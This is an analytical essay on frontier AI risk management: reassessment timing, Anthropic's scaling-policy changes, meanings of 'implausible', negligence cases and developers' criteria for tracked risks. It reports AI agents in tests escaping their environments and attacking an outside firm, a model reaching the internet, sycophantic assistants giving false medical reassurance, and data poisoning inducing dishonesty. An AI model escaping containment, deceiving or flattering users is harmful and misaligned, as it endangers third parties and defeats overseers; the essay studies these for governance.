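Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, give an example of a reassessment with stated reasons. Their employer, Shanghai AI Laboratory, had published a first assessment of frontier models covering seven kinds of risk. In version 1.5, dated 15 February 2026, the researchers tested 13 models from other developers and gave four reasons for doing so:

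- Models had become much better at reasoning and coding.
- More of them worked as agents.
- Researchers had identified new types of risk, such as dishonesty that spreads from a small amount of bad training data.
- Open models had reached about a third of use, measured by text processed, on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models.

Because models had improved, the team added 17 more complex scenarios to its hacking tests, for a total of 32. Because agents had spread, it observed agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found that taking part might not make them less safe. Its experiments on training data were more worrying, since making just 1–5% of the data bad caused dishonesty in unrelated areas. A developer could use this result to decide how carefully to check a model after a small round of further training.

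The team updated five of its seven risk areas. It did not update biological and chemical risks or collusion between agents. Better reasoning and easier access to open models could also help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, so readers should treat the older results on those risks with more caution.

One of the reasons was partly out of date. Liu and colleagues, citing METR's 2025 research, wrote that the length of tasks agents can complete was doubling about every seven months, but METR had already published the 89-day figure in January 2026. Task length grows about 1.8-fold in six months and 3.3-fold in a year if it doubles every seven months, compared with 4-fold and 17-fold if it doubles every 89 days. A team that used the older figure to schedule its next review could easily schedule it too late.

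The evaluation period for the Shanghai tests ended on 31 January, and the only Claude model tested was Sonnet 4.5. By 10 February, Anthropic had published a report on the sabotage risks of Claude Opus 4.6. Any review needs a cut-off date for the models it covers, and publishing that date, as the Shanghai team did, lets readers see which models are missing.

### Have commitments weakened?

Stelling and colleagues found that some companies' commitments appeared to have weakened without clear justification. They point out that if a company doesn't record its changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible adjustment from a lower standard. Anthropic keeps such a record, so outsiders can examine both its changes and its arguments for them.

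| Date | What Anthropic changed | Its reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Extended the testing interval from three months to six | Frequent deadlines left less time for thorough tests |
| May 2025 | Excluded all sophisticated insiders from one of its security standards | Few employees could steal a model, and the main threats didn't depend on their doing so |
| February 2026 | Stopped promising to keep its own models' risks acceptable regardless of what rivals did | If careful companies paused alone, less careful ones would set the pace |
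| July 2026 | Narrowed its threshold for automated AI research | Steady progress, even with much help from AI, might not lead to rapid acceleration |

All four changes relaxed or narrowed something, and Anthropic gave a reason each time. The log also contains changes in the other direction, such as one in April 2026 that lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request an outside review of a risk report. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists the policy changes since the previous report, so readers can see whether the rules changed between the two.

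The most important change came in February. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 weakened that commitment by separating what Anthropic would do alone from what it recommended for the whole industry, and Anthropic explained why. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argued that the company had broken promises that people relied on, which would make it harder for AI companies and governments to trust one another. He also thanked Anthropic for announcing the change in advance.

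There is a good argument for flexible wording. Anthropic once promised to test its models with a margin of six times the computing power, so that it would have warning before they reached a dangerous level, but it later found that its methods couldn't give such predictions confidently. Keeping the number would have made the policy look more precise than the science. Tests chosen years in advance can also miss new dangers.

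A developer can also keep a clear record of goals that are flexible. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic's safety roadmap contains goals that are not hard commitments, but Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) preserves the original wording of one of them. The goal was to have, by 1 January 2027, an internal method that could get past Anthropic's own safeguards against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty programme, which rewards people for finding such weaknesses. Anthropic reports that it finished on 6 October 2026. The company judged for itself whether it had met the goal, but because the original wording is preserved, outsiders can check that the goal didn't change.

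The argument for flexibility is weaker when a company must decide whether it has passed a threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic conceded that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had passed its earlier threshold for automated research, and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. The narrower definition took effect on 8 July. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

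On 10 November, Anthropic announced in a financial filing that it had met its threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it based this on its rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. A day earlier, Anthropic had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. Zinner points out that both statements can be true because the announcement concerns the company's research as a whole, not a single model. Anthropic must get an outside review when a heavily redacted report covers a *model* past the threshold, but it is unclear whether meeting the threshold as a company is enough to require one.

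If METR's suspicion about July is right, almost four months passed before Anthropic reached its decision. At an 89-day doubling time, task length would grow by a factor of about 2.5 in that period. Outsiders also have trouble judging who was right. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its researchers had found most informative, because the information could help other developers advance faster. That may be a good reason, but the redactions mean readers have to rely on METR.

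Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November so that its safety and security measures could keep up. Version 3.4 didn't require a pause merely because the company had met the threshold. The pause is the best evidence so far that a developer with flexible rules may still act cautiously. It doesn't fully answer thezvi's objection, in a second post, that outsiders have to trust Anthropic because it can change its policy at any time. A company that chooses to pause can also choose when to resume, and a pause in general release need not stop training or internal use.

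Developers have a much better case for flexibility about tests than about deadlines, approvers and records. New research can make a test obsolete within months, but that is no reason to stop naming the person who approves a report or explaining why a rule has changed. A developer could keep its methods open to change and still commit to a date for the next review and keep a log that marks each change as stricter or looser. If it postponed the review, it would have to record that as a looser commitment and explain why.

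## What it means to call a scenario implausible

A developer that logs changes to its rules can also log the scenarios it decides not to track, but this log will be of little use if the only reason given for each exclusion is "implausible". People use that word for at least five different claims, and evidence that settles one may have no bearing on the others.

| Claim | Evidence that supports it | What would overturn it |
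|---|---|---|
| The scenario is impossible under stated conditions | An inspection showing that the conditions hold and rule the scenario out | A condition that was false or has changed |
| It is very improbable | Records of similar events, tests, estimates for each step | Near misses, or a step that has become more likely |
| Nobody can describe a causal path to it | A serious search by people with varied expertise | One workable path |
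| A reasonable person would not foresee it | What specialists knew and wrote at the time | A warning or earlier incident that such a person should have known about |
| The model would add nothing to it | A comparison with what people can do without the model | The loss of the alternative, or proof that the model works better |

The first claim, that a scenario is impossible, holds only if its conditions do. An agent without permission to submit code can't submit a backdoor. But if there is a 1 in 50 chance that someone has granted the permission by mistake, the scenario is improbable rather than impossible, with a probability of up to 1 in 50. In 2026, developers found that some test environments they had considered isolated were not.

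Calling a scenario improbable requires evidence about how often it happens, and a test record with no failures is weaker evidence than it looks. If the coding agent ignores every planted instruction in 500 tests, the true rate at which it obeys them could still be as high as about 1 in 170 (the upper limit at 95% confidence).

The third claim depends on who did the searching. If three engineers spend an afternoon looking for a path and find none, that is weak evidence, because a virologist might find one quickly. OpenAI's framework still uses something like this sense, since it counts a risk as plausible only if someone can identify a causal pathway to severe harm. The European Commission's Code treats the search as part of the developer's job, because its glossary defines risk modelling as a structured process for specifying such pathways.

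The fifth claim, that the model adds nothing, is about the model's effect on the risk rather than the scenario's plausibility. Let *p*₀ be the probability of some harm without the model and *p*₁ the probability with it. A scenario is improbable if *p*₁ is small, while the model adds nothing if *p*₁ − *p*₀ is zero. Criminals will certainly send fraudulent emails tomorrow, so a model that writes one more may add almost nothing to that scenario. If instead a model raises the chance of a disaster from one in a billion to one in a million, the disaster is still very improbable, but the model accounts for nearly all of the risk. A developer may have good reasons to set aside a scenario to which its model adds nothing, but if it records the reason as "implausible", a later reader will look for the wrong kind of evidence.

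### What a reasonable person would foresee

The fourth claim has a long history in negligence law, where courts decide after an accident whether someone should have taken precautions. Judges in these cases had to separate several of the same claims, though their rulings don't establish what a developer should monitor.

In October 1951 the engineers of the ship *Wagon Mound* carelessly let a large quantity of furnace oil overflow into Sydney Harbour. The oil drifted to a wharf where men were welding. The wharf's manager stopped the work and asked for advice, then resumed it after others assured him that the welding was safe. Two days after the spill the oil caught fire and damaged the wharf and two ships. Oil of this kind is extremely hard to light in the open. The fire most likely started when hot metal fell on something flammable floating in the oil.

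The wharf's owners sued first and lost. In 1961 the Privy Council, a court in London that then heard appeals from Australia, held that nobody could have foreseen the fire. The owners of the ships sued next over the same fire and won, in the Privy Council's *Overseas Tankship v. Miller Steamship Co. (Wagon Mound No. 2)* (1966). The outcome changed because the evidence was different. The wharf's owners had a reason not to argue that the ship's engineers should have foreseen a fire. The engineers' side could have replied that the wharf's manager should have foreseen it too, and a plaintiff who was partly to blame then recovered nothing. So the first court heard little about whether the oil could burn. A developer's risk team can likewise hear too little about a risk if everyone at the meeting would rather not find a reason to delay the launch.

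The second judgment distinguishes events that seem physically impossible, possibilities so far-fetched that a reasonable person would ignore them, and real risks, including very small ones. The court's example of a small risk came from *Bolton v Stone*, an earlier case in which a cricket ball hit a woman on a quiet road outside the ground. Players had hit balls onto that road about six times in 28 years, so the accident was plainly foreseeable, although a ball would hit someone perhaps once in thousands of years. The cricket club didn't have to pay damages. But the Privy Council added that a reasonable person ignores a small real risk only for a valid reason, such as the expense of removing it. The engineers had no such reason, because stopping the leak would have been easy and would have saved money.

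*Wyong Shire Council v Shirt* (1980) turned this into a test that Australian courts used for years. According to Lawlife's *Wyong Shire Council v Shirt (1980) 146 CLR 40*, a water-skier who became quadriplegic in an accident said that signs reading "deep water" had misled him about where it was safe to ski. He won, with one judge dissenting. Justice Mason wrote that a risk "which is not far-fetched or fanciful is real and therefore foreseeable", even if it is extremely unlikely. If the risk is foreseeable, the court then asks what a reasonable person would have done about it, weighing the size and probability of the risk against the expense, difficulty and inconvenience of acting, and against the person's other responsibilities.

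Very few risks fail the first part of that test, although New South Wales has since made it somewhat harder to satisfy. The state's *Civil Liability Amendment (Personal Responsibility) Act 2002* requires a risk to be both foreseeable and "not insignificant". The state's Court of Appeal considered this a slightly more demanding standard in a 2010 case, according to Mondaq's *Nature of duty of care owed by occupiers of domestic premises*.

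A later case against the same council, *Vairy v Wyong Shire Council* (2005), shows how much can depend on the second part. A man was paralysed after diving from a rock platform into the sea. Justice Hayne of the High Court of Australia wrote that a court must look forward from before the injury, not back from what happened. The danger was still foreseeable when seen that way, but the man lost. Justice Gummow pointed out that the council looked after 27 kilometres of coastline with many similar dangers, and asked why it should have had to put a warning at this spot and not at all the others.

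Developers often confuse the question of whether a scenario is plausible with the question of what to do about it. Being unable to afford tests for a scenario may be a good reason not to run them, but it has no bearing on whether the scenario is plausible.

The EU's AI Act also relies on foreseeability. It defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as a use outside an AI system's intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. The definition doesn't explain "reasonably foreseeable" or set a minimum probability. It also doesn't mention the cost of precautions, so it is closer to the first part of the *Shirt* test than to the second. But European courts need not follow Australian ones and could read the phrase more narrowly.

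The Act uses the term mainly for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The makers of these systems can state what they are for, but a general-purpose model has such a broad purpose that it is hard to say which uses fall outside it. For the most capable models, the Act's definition of systemic risk matters more. It includes "reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on health, safety and society, which would cover harm from ordinary use as well as misuse.

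### Why a detailed story can seem more likely

Whatever standard a team adopts, its members will usually judge a scenario after hearing it as a story, which predictably leads them to overestimate the probability of detailed scenarios. Adding a detail can never make a story more probable, because the longer story comes true only if the shorter one does (P(A and B) ≤ P(A)). But a detail that supplies a cause or a motive often makes the story more convincing.

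Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested this on 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would suspend relations. Other questions followed the same pattern.

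| Who estimated | Outcome alone | Outcome with a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | Suspension of relations: 0.14% | Invasion of Poland and suspension: 0.47% |
| Forecasters | 30% fall in US oil consumption: 0.22% | Dramatic rise in oil prices and the same fall: 0.36% |
| Students | Flood in North America that drowns over 1,000 people: 2.2% | Californian earthquake that causes such a flood: 3.1% |

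The figures are geometric means, which a few very high answers distort less than an ordinary average. The forecasters who heard about Poland gave a probability more than three times as high for an event that could only be less likely. Each forecaster saw only one version, so none of them contradicted themselves. A risk team is in a similar position, because it rarely has the shorter version of a scenario beside the longer one.

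A motive can have the same effect. Students read about a man under police investigation and ranked several possible findings by how likely they were. When one finding was that he had killed an employee, 23% ranked it above the finding that he was a drug addict. When it was that he had killed an employee to stop him talking to the police, 50% did. The second finding is less probable, because he might have killed the employee for some other reason, but the motive makes it a better story.

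Putting both versions side by side doesn't necessarily help. In the best-known experiment, students read about Linda, who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about social justice. Then 142 of them chose whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the second. Practising physicians made the same mistake. When they ranked a patient's likely symptoms, an average of 91% ranked a combination of a typical and an unusual symptom above the unusual symptom alone.

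Some psychologists reply that people in ordinary conversation don't use "probable" in its mathematical sense and may take it to mean something closer to "plausible". That may explain part of the Linda result. It is a less convincing explanation for the forecasters, who gave numerical probabilities, or for the students who bet on Linda's job. Of those students, 56% still chose the longer description. A more important limitation is that Tversky and Kahneman designed their questions to produce the error, so we can't tell from the results how often people make it in real planning.

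The experiments also suggest a remedy. When students estimated what percentage of men in a survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% gave the second group the higher figure. Only 25% made this error when they estimated how many of 100 men belonged to each group, and 11% did when they first estimated how many of the men were over 55. A risk team could estimate in how many of 1,000 similar companies a scenario would happen within a year, and estimate the outcome alone before adding the cause. However, the experiments used simple questions about groups of people, so the improvement would probably be smaller for events that have never happened.

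Stories can also lead a team to underestimate a risk. A scenario with five steps, each 80% likely, has a probability of 0.8⁵, or about 33%, even though it sounds almost inevitable. Suppose another harm can happen in ten independent ways, each 5% likely. The chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, though none of the ten makes a convincing story. A team that considers them one at a time could call all ten implausible and leave out the larger risk.

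### Plausible without being probable

Many scenario planners prefer to judge whether a scenario is plausible rather than how probable it is. They call a scenario plausible if its steps fit together and fit what people know about the world. One reason they avoid probabilities is that a new field may have no frequencies from which to estimate them. Planners also worry that if they rank scenarios by likelihood, managers will prepare only for the first, which is usually a continuation of the present. Planners who use RAND's assumption-based planning also check whether a plausible event could break an assumption without estimating the event's probability.

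A developer with 60 scenarios and enough specialists for 20 has to choose among them. Its choice implies a judgment about which ones are likely and severe enough to deserve attention, even if nobody writes down a probability. If "plausible" means only that a story is coherent, that judgment is open to the same error the forecasters made, since the invasion of Poland made the story of the diplomatic crisis more coherent.

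Tversky and Kahneman accept that a story can stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome is feasible, or help set bounds on its probability, but they object to using stories as the main way of estimating that probability. So a coherent story is enough reason to put a scenario on the risk map, but the developer needs other evidence to decide how much attention it deserves. The lack of a coherent story is a poor reason to leave a scenario out, because it may mean only that nobody has worked on one yet.

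### A model without tools that makes purchases

If a chat model can only return text, and no software or person acts on that text, it can't place an order. A scenario in which it buys things without permission is therefore impossible.

The developer may not control the condition, though. Under the European Commission's Code, an assessment should take account of the software a customer may build a model into, as far as this is reasonably foreseeable. If a shop feeds the model's answers into its ordering system, those answers can trigger purchases even though the developer never gave the model a tool. This is reasonably foreseeable because customers often connect models to other software. The entry should therefore read "impossible while nothing acts on the model's output", and someone should check whether that is still true.

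Whether a scenario is implausible also depends on how it is worded. A model without tools could still persuade a user to buy something, so the lack of tools does not make that scenario implausible.

### A model that swings a national election

This scenario is clearly possible, and the earlier example of a consultant whose AI assistant talks privately to two million voters provides a causal path. The scenario is also hard to call unforeseeable, since the Code warns that harmful manipulation could undermine democratic processes.

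The scenario's probability depends heavily on the election. The consultant's assistant shifted the margin by 20,000 votes. At the same rate, it would have to talk to 50 million people to overturn a lead of 500,000. The rival campaign might also use a similar assistant, and the effects could then partly cancel. Calling the scenario "very improbable" could therefore be right for one country and wrong for another with closer elections.

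The absence of known cases is not reliable evidence that a model is unlikely to change a national election, because so many things influence the result that analysts might not be able to tell, even afterwards, whether a model had changed it. A developer might have a stronger argument that its model adds nothing to the advertising, volunteers and other companies' models that campaigns already have. That could be true, but the developer would have to compare its model with those alternatives, and the comparison would not change the probability of a manipulated election.

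### Hundreds of test agents that attack an outside firm

We now know that this happened in July 2026. To judge fairly how plausible it was beforehand, we can imagine a risk team discussing it in December 2025. The team knows that developers run many copies of a model at once and test how well it can hack. It has read about the espionage campaign run through Claude Code, but it can't know about the 2026 break-ins.

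The team couldn't reasonably have said that the model would add nothing. Other companies' models were no substitute, since the attack would come from the developer's own test and wouldn't happen if the developer cancelled it. The team could have correctly called the scenario impossible only if the test environment was isolated, which somebody would have had to check.

"Very improbable" was a more defensible answer, at least for the full scenario. Suppose the team had estimated a 2% chance that test agents would break into an outside system within a year and, if that happened, a 5% chance that hundreds would join in. The full scenario would then have had a probability of 0.1%. But a team that considered only the full scenario could have dismissed the 2% risk along with it, so the shorter version, "test agents damage someone else's system", was the better entry for the map.

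A team that made a serious attempt in 2025 would probably have found a path to the shorter version. The Code, published that July, lists offensive cyber skills, access to tools, running in parallel, collusion with other AI models and interactions between AI systems among its sources of risk. Together these come close to describing the attack. However, the list has 37 items, which gives 435,897 possible sets of five. The right five are obvious to someone who knows what happened, but a team in 2025 had no easy way to pick them out. Still, the Code also asked developers to extrapolate from research trends when identifying risks, and agents were already getting better at hacking and working in larger numbers.

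Under the *Shirt* test, that version was foreseeable, because it was not fanciful that an agent trained to find security flaws would find one in its own test environment. It is harder to say what the developer should have done about it. Checking whether a test network is connected to the internet would have exposed the open connections in Anthropic's tests, and it costs very little, much like stopping the leak on the *Wagon Mound*. The check wouldn't have stopped OpenAI's agents, which got out through an unknown flaw. Monitoring every run might have stopped them, but it would have added noticeably to computing costs, and in December 2025 a careful developer could have doubted that the risk justified the expense.

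## The tests developers use to leave a risk off the list

A developer may leave a plausible risk off the list it tracks. OpenAI and Meta each publish a set of conditions, and a risk must meet all of them to be listed. Only one condition in each set concerns plausibility. The others exclude risks that are too small, too slow, too hard to measure or achievable without AI.

### The conditions side by side

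OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 sets five conditions for making a risk a tracked category. If a risk meets all five, the company tests for it before each release the framework covers and prepares safeguards in advance.

1. The risk is plausible, meaning that someone can identify a causal pathway from the model to severe harm.
2. It is measurable, so that tests of the model's capabilities closely track the potential for that harm.
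3. It is severe. The harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars.
4. It is net new. Nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with tools like those of 2021 and no frontier AI.
5. It is instantaneous or irremediable. People feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to put it right.

The five conditions still appear to be in force. In August 2026, OpenAI wrote that it needed a broader approach than this framework provided, but it was still using the framework two weeks later when it placed Astra at the Critical level.

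A risk that does not meet every condition can become a "research category", which OpenAI studies but does not measure at every release. One example is long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. OpenAI made it a research category because it had not yet worked out well enough how the harm would happen. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 looked much like this risk, though the damage was far below the level that OpenAI calls severe. OpenAI had given the danger some attention, since its framework required a report on safeguards against misalignment for any model rated High or Critical in a tracked category.

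OpenAI took some of its conditions from Meta's first framework. Meta's second framework, published in April 2026, has four conditions. To count as plausible, a risk needs both a causal pathway and a scenario that Meta can simulate, although measurement isn't a separate condition. A risk that nobody knows how to simulate therefore fails the plausibility test, even though being hard to simulate doesn't make it less likely.

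The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes four features that such risks share. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It offers the features as a non-binding guide for deciding whether to add a newly found risk.

The EU Code always keeps its four specified risks on the list. Any other risk must have three essential characteristics: it must be specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, it must have a significant impact on the EU market, and that impact must be able to spread at scale. Speed and irreversibility count towards calling a risk systemic, but a risk can qualify without them.

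| Condition | OpenAI | Meta | Frontier Model Forum | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path to harm | A causal pathway | A causal pathway and a scenario that the company can simulate | A credible pathway, even to an unlikely harm | Actual or reasonably foreseeable effects |
| Size | Thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Large-scale and devastating | Many people, or tens of billions of dollars | Significant impact on the EU market |
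| What AI adds | Impossible with tools like those of 2021 | Impossible without general-purpose AI | More than a similarly effective alternative | Specific to the most advanced capabilities |
| Speed | Immediate or irremediable | Immediate or irremediable | Instantaneous or potentially irreversible | Not essential |
| Measurement | Tests must closely track the harm | Part of the first condition | Not a condition | Not a condition |

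Only the first row concerns plausibility, and none of the four tests sets a minimum probability. The Forum says a very severe risk can belong on the list even if it is unlikely, but it also warns developers against becoming too speculative.

The third row covers what the model adds to a risk. OpenAI and Meta both measure this against a world without frontier AI, so neither can exclude a risk because a rival's chatbot already poses it. If every developer instead compared its model with the last one released, the accepted risk could rise with each release. The Forum's wording is less clear, because "existing tools" could include other companies' models.

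The size condition also excludes many risks. A cyberattack that killed 500 people would be ten times California's threshold for a catastrophic risk but still too small for OpenAI's tracked categories. OpenAI argues that a high threshold keeps attention on the worst dangers, and that other parts of its safety work deal with lesser ones.

Measurability is the hardest condition to defend as a reason for leaving a risk off the list. The practical argument for it is that a company can't promise stronger safeguards at a certain level of ability if it can't tell when a model has reached that level. But a lack of tests is a limitation of the developer's methods rather than a feature of the risk itself. A company could restrict the model until it has better tests, and dropping the risk from the list does nothing to encourage that.

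### A slow harm and a sudden one

Two hypothetical cases show how much speed matters. In the first, someone with basic laboratory training uses a model to make a known virus and releases it, killing 10,000 people within two months.

In the second, a chat assistant with 500 million users tends to agree with them. Some have worrying symptoms and want to hear that nothing is wrong, so the assistant tells them that. Each year one user in a million puts off seeing a doctor and dies as a result. That is 500 deaths a year, or 5,000 in ten years, spread across dozens of countries, and each looks like an ordinary late diagnosis.

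| Test | Release of a virus | Ten years of false reassurance |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Meets all five conditions | Fails on speed, and probably on measurement |
| Meta | Meets all four conditions | Fails on speed |
| Frontier Model Forum | Has all four features | Lacks the feature of speed |
| EU Code | Already a specified risk | Depends on whether the risk is specific to advanced models |

Although the deaths in the second case are irreversible, the harm as a whole is less so, because the developer could retrain the assistant next month and prevent most of the later deaths. But someone has to notice the pattern first, and a company that has left the risk off its list has one less reason to look for it.

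Measurement is a problem because OpenAI's condition refers to tests of capability, and agreeing with people is a propensity. Testers could easily measure how often the assistant agrees, but the figure would be little help in estimating how many users die. Under the EU Code, a developer could argue that weaker models flatter people too, so the risk isn't specific to advanced ones. A regulator might reply that people trust a more capable assistant with more serious questions.

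The Forum stresses speed because sudden harms give little warning, so safeguards have to be in place beforehand. This is a good argument for dealing with the virus first. Meta acknowledges that some catastrophic harms unfold gradually or can be partly remedied, and says it handles them through processes outside the framework. Readers of the framework can't check how well those processes work.

Meta does track one harm that is spread over many people but isn't slow. Its cybersecurity section includes fraud on a huge scale, in which AI finds victims, wins their confidence over many messages and launders their money. Thousands of people lose their savings, and each feels the loss immediately.

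Meta's framework also describes a gradual harm that could become impossible to reverse. As organisations rely more on AI, their staff may lose the skills to supervise it, until they can no longer step in when a system malfunctions. For most of that time the harm would fail the speed condition, because people could still retrain and take back control. It would meet the condition only once they couldn't, when putting it on the list would no longer help much. (Meta classes it as an "emerging" outcome that needs further research.)

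### Persuasion

OpenAI tracked persuasion in the first version of its Preparedness Framework and dropped it in April 2025. It said that many of the dangers needed society-wide solutions and that persuasion did not fit its new criteria. It still prohibited the use of its products for political campaigning, investigated influence operations, and supported work on labelling AI-generated content. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi objected that the company was downgrading and excluding key risk areas. He also called OpenAI's list of changes incomplete and warned readers not to rely on it.

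OpenAI did not say which of the five conditions persuasion failed. The consultant whose assistant talks privately to two million voters before an election is a test case. The causal pathway is clear enough to meet the plausibility condition.

Whether the risk is net new depends on who is running the campaign. At ten minutes each, two million conversations would take about 333,000 hours, or a month's work for roughly 2,100 full-time canvassers. A presidential campaign might manage that without AI, but a consultant working for a regional candidate could not. The risk could therefore count as net new for the consultant, because OpenAI's wording allows an outcome to be new for a particular kind of person or at a particular cost.

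*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) weakens two of the other possible reasons for leaving a risk off the list. It found that AI persuaded people better than champion debaters did, and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Researchers can therefore measure persuasion against a demanding human baseline, and AI can do more than replace people who were already available. If the donation ratio held for votes, which is a large assumption, the consultant's rivals would need about 6,000 canvassers to keep up.

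The severity condition is a better explanation. OpenAI measures severity in deaths, grave injuries and dollars, and a stolen election need not cause much of any of these. Hackenburg and colleagues' results don't change that, since getting someone to donate is very different from changing who governs a country. Whether persuasion meets the speed condition is arguable, because an election result takes effect quickly and courts seldom overturn one, while a slow shift in public opinion leaves time to respond. On this reading, persuasion is off the list because of how OpenAI defines harm, and better evidence about what models can do would not put it back.

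Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025. The category covers models that could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. Google DeepMind said the addition came from its own research into how AI manipulates people.

Manipulation has since returned to one of OpenAI's documents because of the law. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its obligations in California and the EU, and includes harmful manipulation among four categories of systemic risk. When OpenAI (2026) published it on 28 May, the company said the older Preparedness Framework, which does not list manipulation, was still the foundation of its approach.

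The legal list's entry on manipulation has little detail. The company estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three categories and divides each into three tiers. For manipulation, it gives no table of tiers, calls its approach exploratory, and argues that monitoring after release works better than testing beforehand. The argument is partly right, because an influence operation depends on networks of accounts and on how messages spread, which a test of the model alone can't show. But the EU Code still requires tests, and the June results suggest that some useful ones are feasible. The governance framework is only a public summary for EU purposes, so the version the AI Office sees may contain more.

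### Nuclear weapons and loss of control

OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to its research categories in the same revision that dropped persuasion. It pointed out that a bomb-maker needs fissile material, specialised equipment and classified knowledge, and that nobody can fully study the danger outside a classified setting. Meta lists the same weapons as an emerging area because materials are the main obstacle and an AI model can't supply them.

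These reasons need different follow-up. Meta argues that expert advice adds little for someone who has no uranium. That would no longer hold if the materials became easier to get, or if a model helped people steal them. OpenAI's reason is partly its own limited access to information, which cooperation with a government could resolve. Neither company thinks the harm is too small to include. OpenAI expects nuclear risks to be much more severe than radiological ones, so it gives nuclear risks priority in its research.

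The published lists grew in 2026. Besides OpenAI's legal list, the additions included three from Meta in April. Meta made loss of control its third full risk domain and added two emerging areas, nuclear and radiological risk and physical autonomy, in which AI operates machinery such as swarms of drones. For physical autonomy, Meta suggests a test that could rule out the danger with little effort. A model that can't fly a simulated drone down a street and land it on a particular piece of furniture probably can't direct an attack.

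Meta also chose which parts of loss of control to track by how well it could measure them. It now tests for two failures, losing the ability to evaluate a model before release and losing the ability to monitor it in use. It left a third, losing the ability to contain a model, among the emerging outcomes because methods for testing it were too immature. Three months later, OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment. Meta had already thought of this general kind of failure, so the problem was its requirement that a risk be measurable before it gets full treatment.

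### The objection that no list can be complete

Some dangers never reach any of these tests because nobody thinks of them. Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, argue that this undermines the whole approach. They wrote it, in their own names, for a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival. Their argument has four premises:

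1. Developers protect against the scenarios that their staff and advisers have imagined.
2. The imagined scenarios are neither complete nor a representative sample of the real dangers.
3. A model's abilities tend to improve together, so one that has crossed a threshold on the list may also have crossed one that isn't on it.
4. The worst missed danger could be human extinction, so even one miss may be too many.

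They conclude that a developer has to estimate the total risk, including risks nobody has described, and stop if it exceeds the benefits. Showing that every risk on its list is under control isn't enough to justify going ahead.

The first premise is less true than it was. Collman and colleagues examined five frameworks dating from 2023 to early 2025, and several developers have since revised theirs. Some newer safeguards also don't depend on a list of scenarios. OpenAI's monitoring caught the model that reached the live internet in September 2026, and would have caught it whatever the model was trying to do there. But people still have to decide what a monitor treats as suspicious, which also takes imagination.

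The second premise is hard to deny, and Meta concedes half of it in a footnote, saying it can't claim to have anticipated every scenario. Collman and colleagues also give an example of the gap. In March 2025 Anthropic left persuasion out of its commitments because nobody understood it well enough. In the same policy, Anthropic promised to make a compelling case that no threat it wasn't evaluating posed a substantial risk, which is hard to do for a danger the company says it doesn't understand.

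How much a gap matters depends on whether anyone is looking for it. If harms occur at random, protecting against 99% of the ways they can happen prevents about 99% of them. An attacker who tries every way in will find the other 1%, and then the protection may be almost useless. Collman and colleagues expect advanced AI to behave like the attacker. The attack on Hugging Face supports their view, because the agents got out through a flaw nobody knew about. But an assistant that gives false reassurance isn't searching for gaps, so a list with a few gaps is still very useful for harms like that.

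Collman and colleagues point out that people who doubt the fourth premise can still accept a weaker version of the argument, because a missed danger that kills thousands would be bad enough. Their conclusion is harder to act on, because nobody has data on dangers that nobody has described. One team might put the figure at 0.1% and another at 10%. Collman and colleagues accept that the number may be a guess, but they want companies to publish it anyway so that others can dispute it.

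### An experiment with missing branches

A gap in a list would do less damage if readers could notice it. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested whether they can. A fault tree is a diagram that divides a failure into its possible causes, and theirs showed why a car might not start. The full version had six main branches and a seventh for all other problems. Participants estimated what share of failures belonged to each branch.

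Other participants saw a tree with three of the six main branches missing. They should have moved the missing causes into "all other problems", since those causes still stop cars from starting.

| Main branches shown | Share given to "all other problems" | Share it should have received |
|---|---|---|
| All six | 7.8% | |
| Battery, fuel system, other engine faults | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Starting system, ignition, vandalism | 22.7% | 61.1% |

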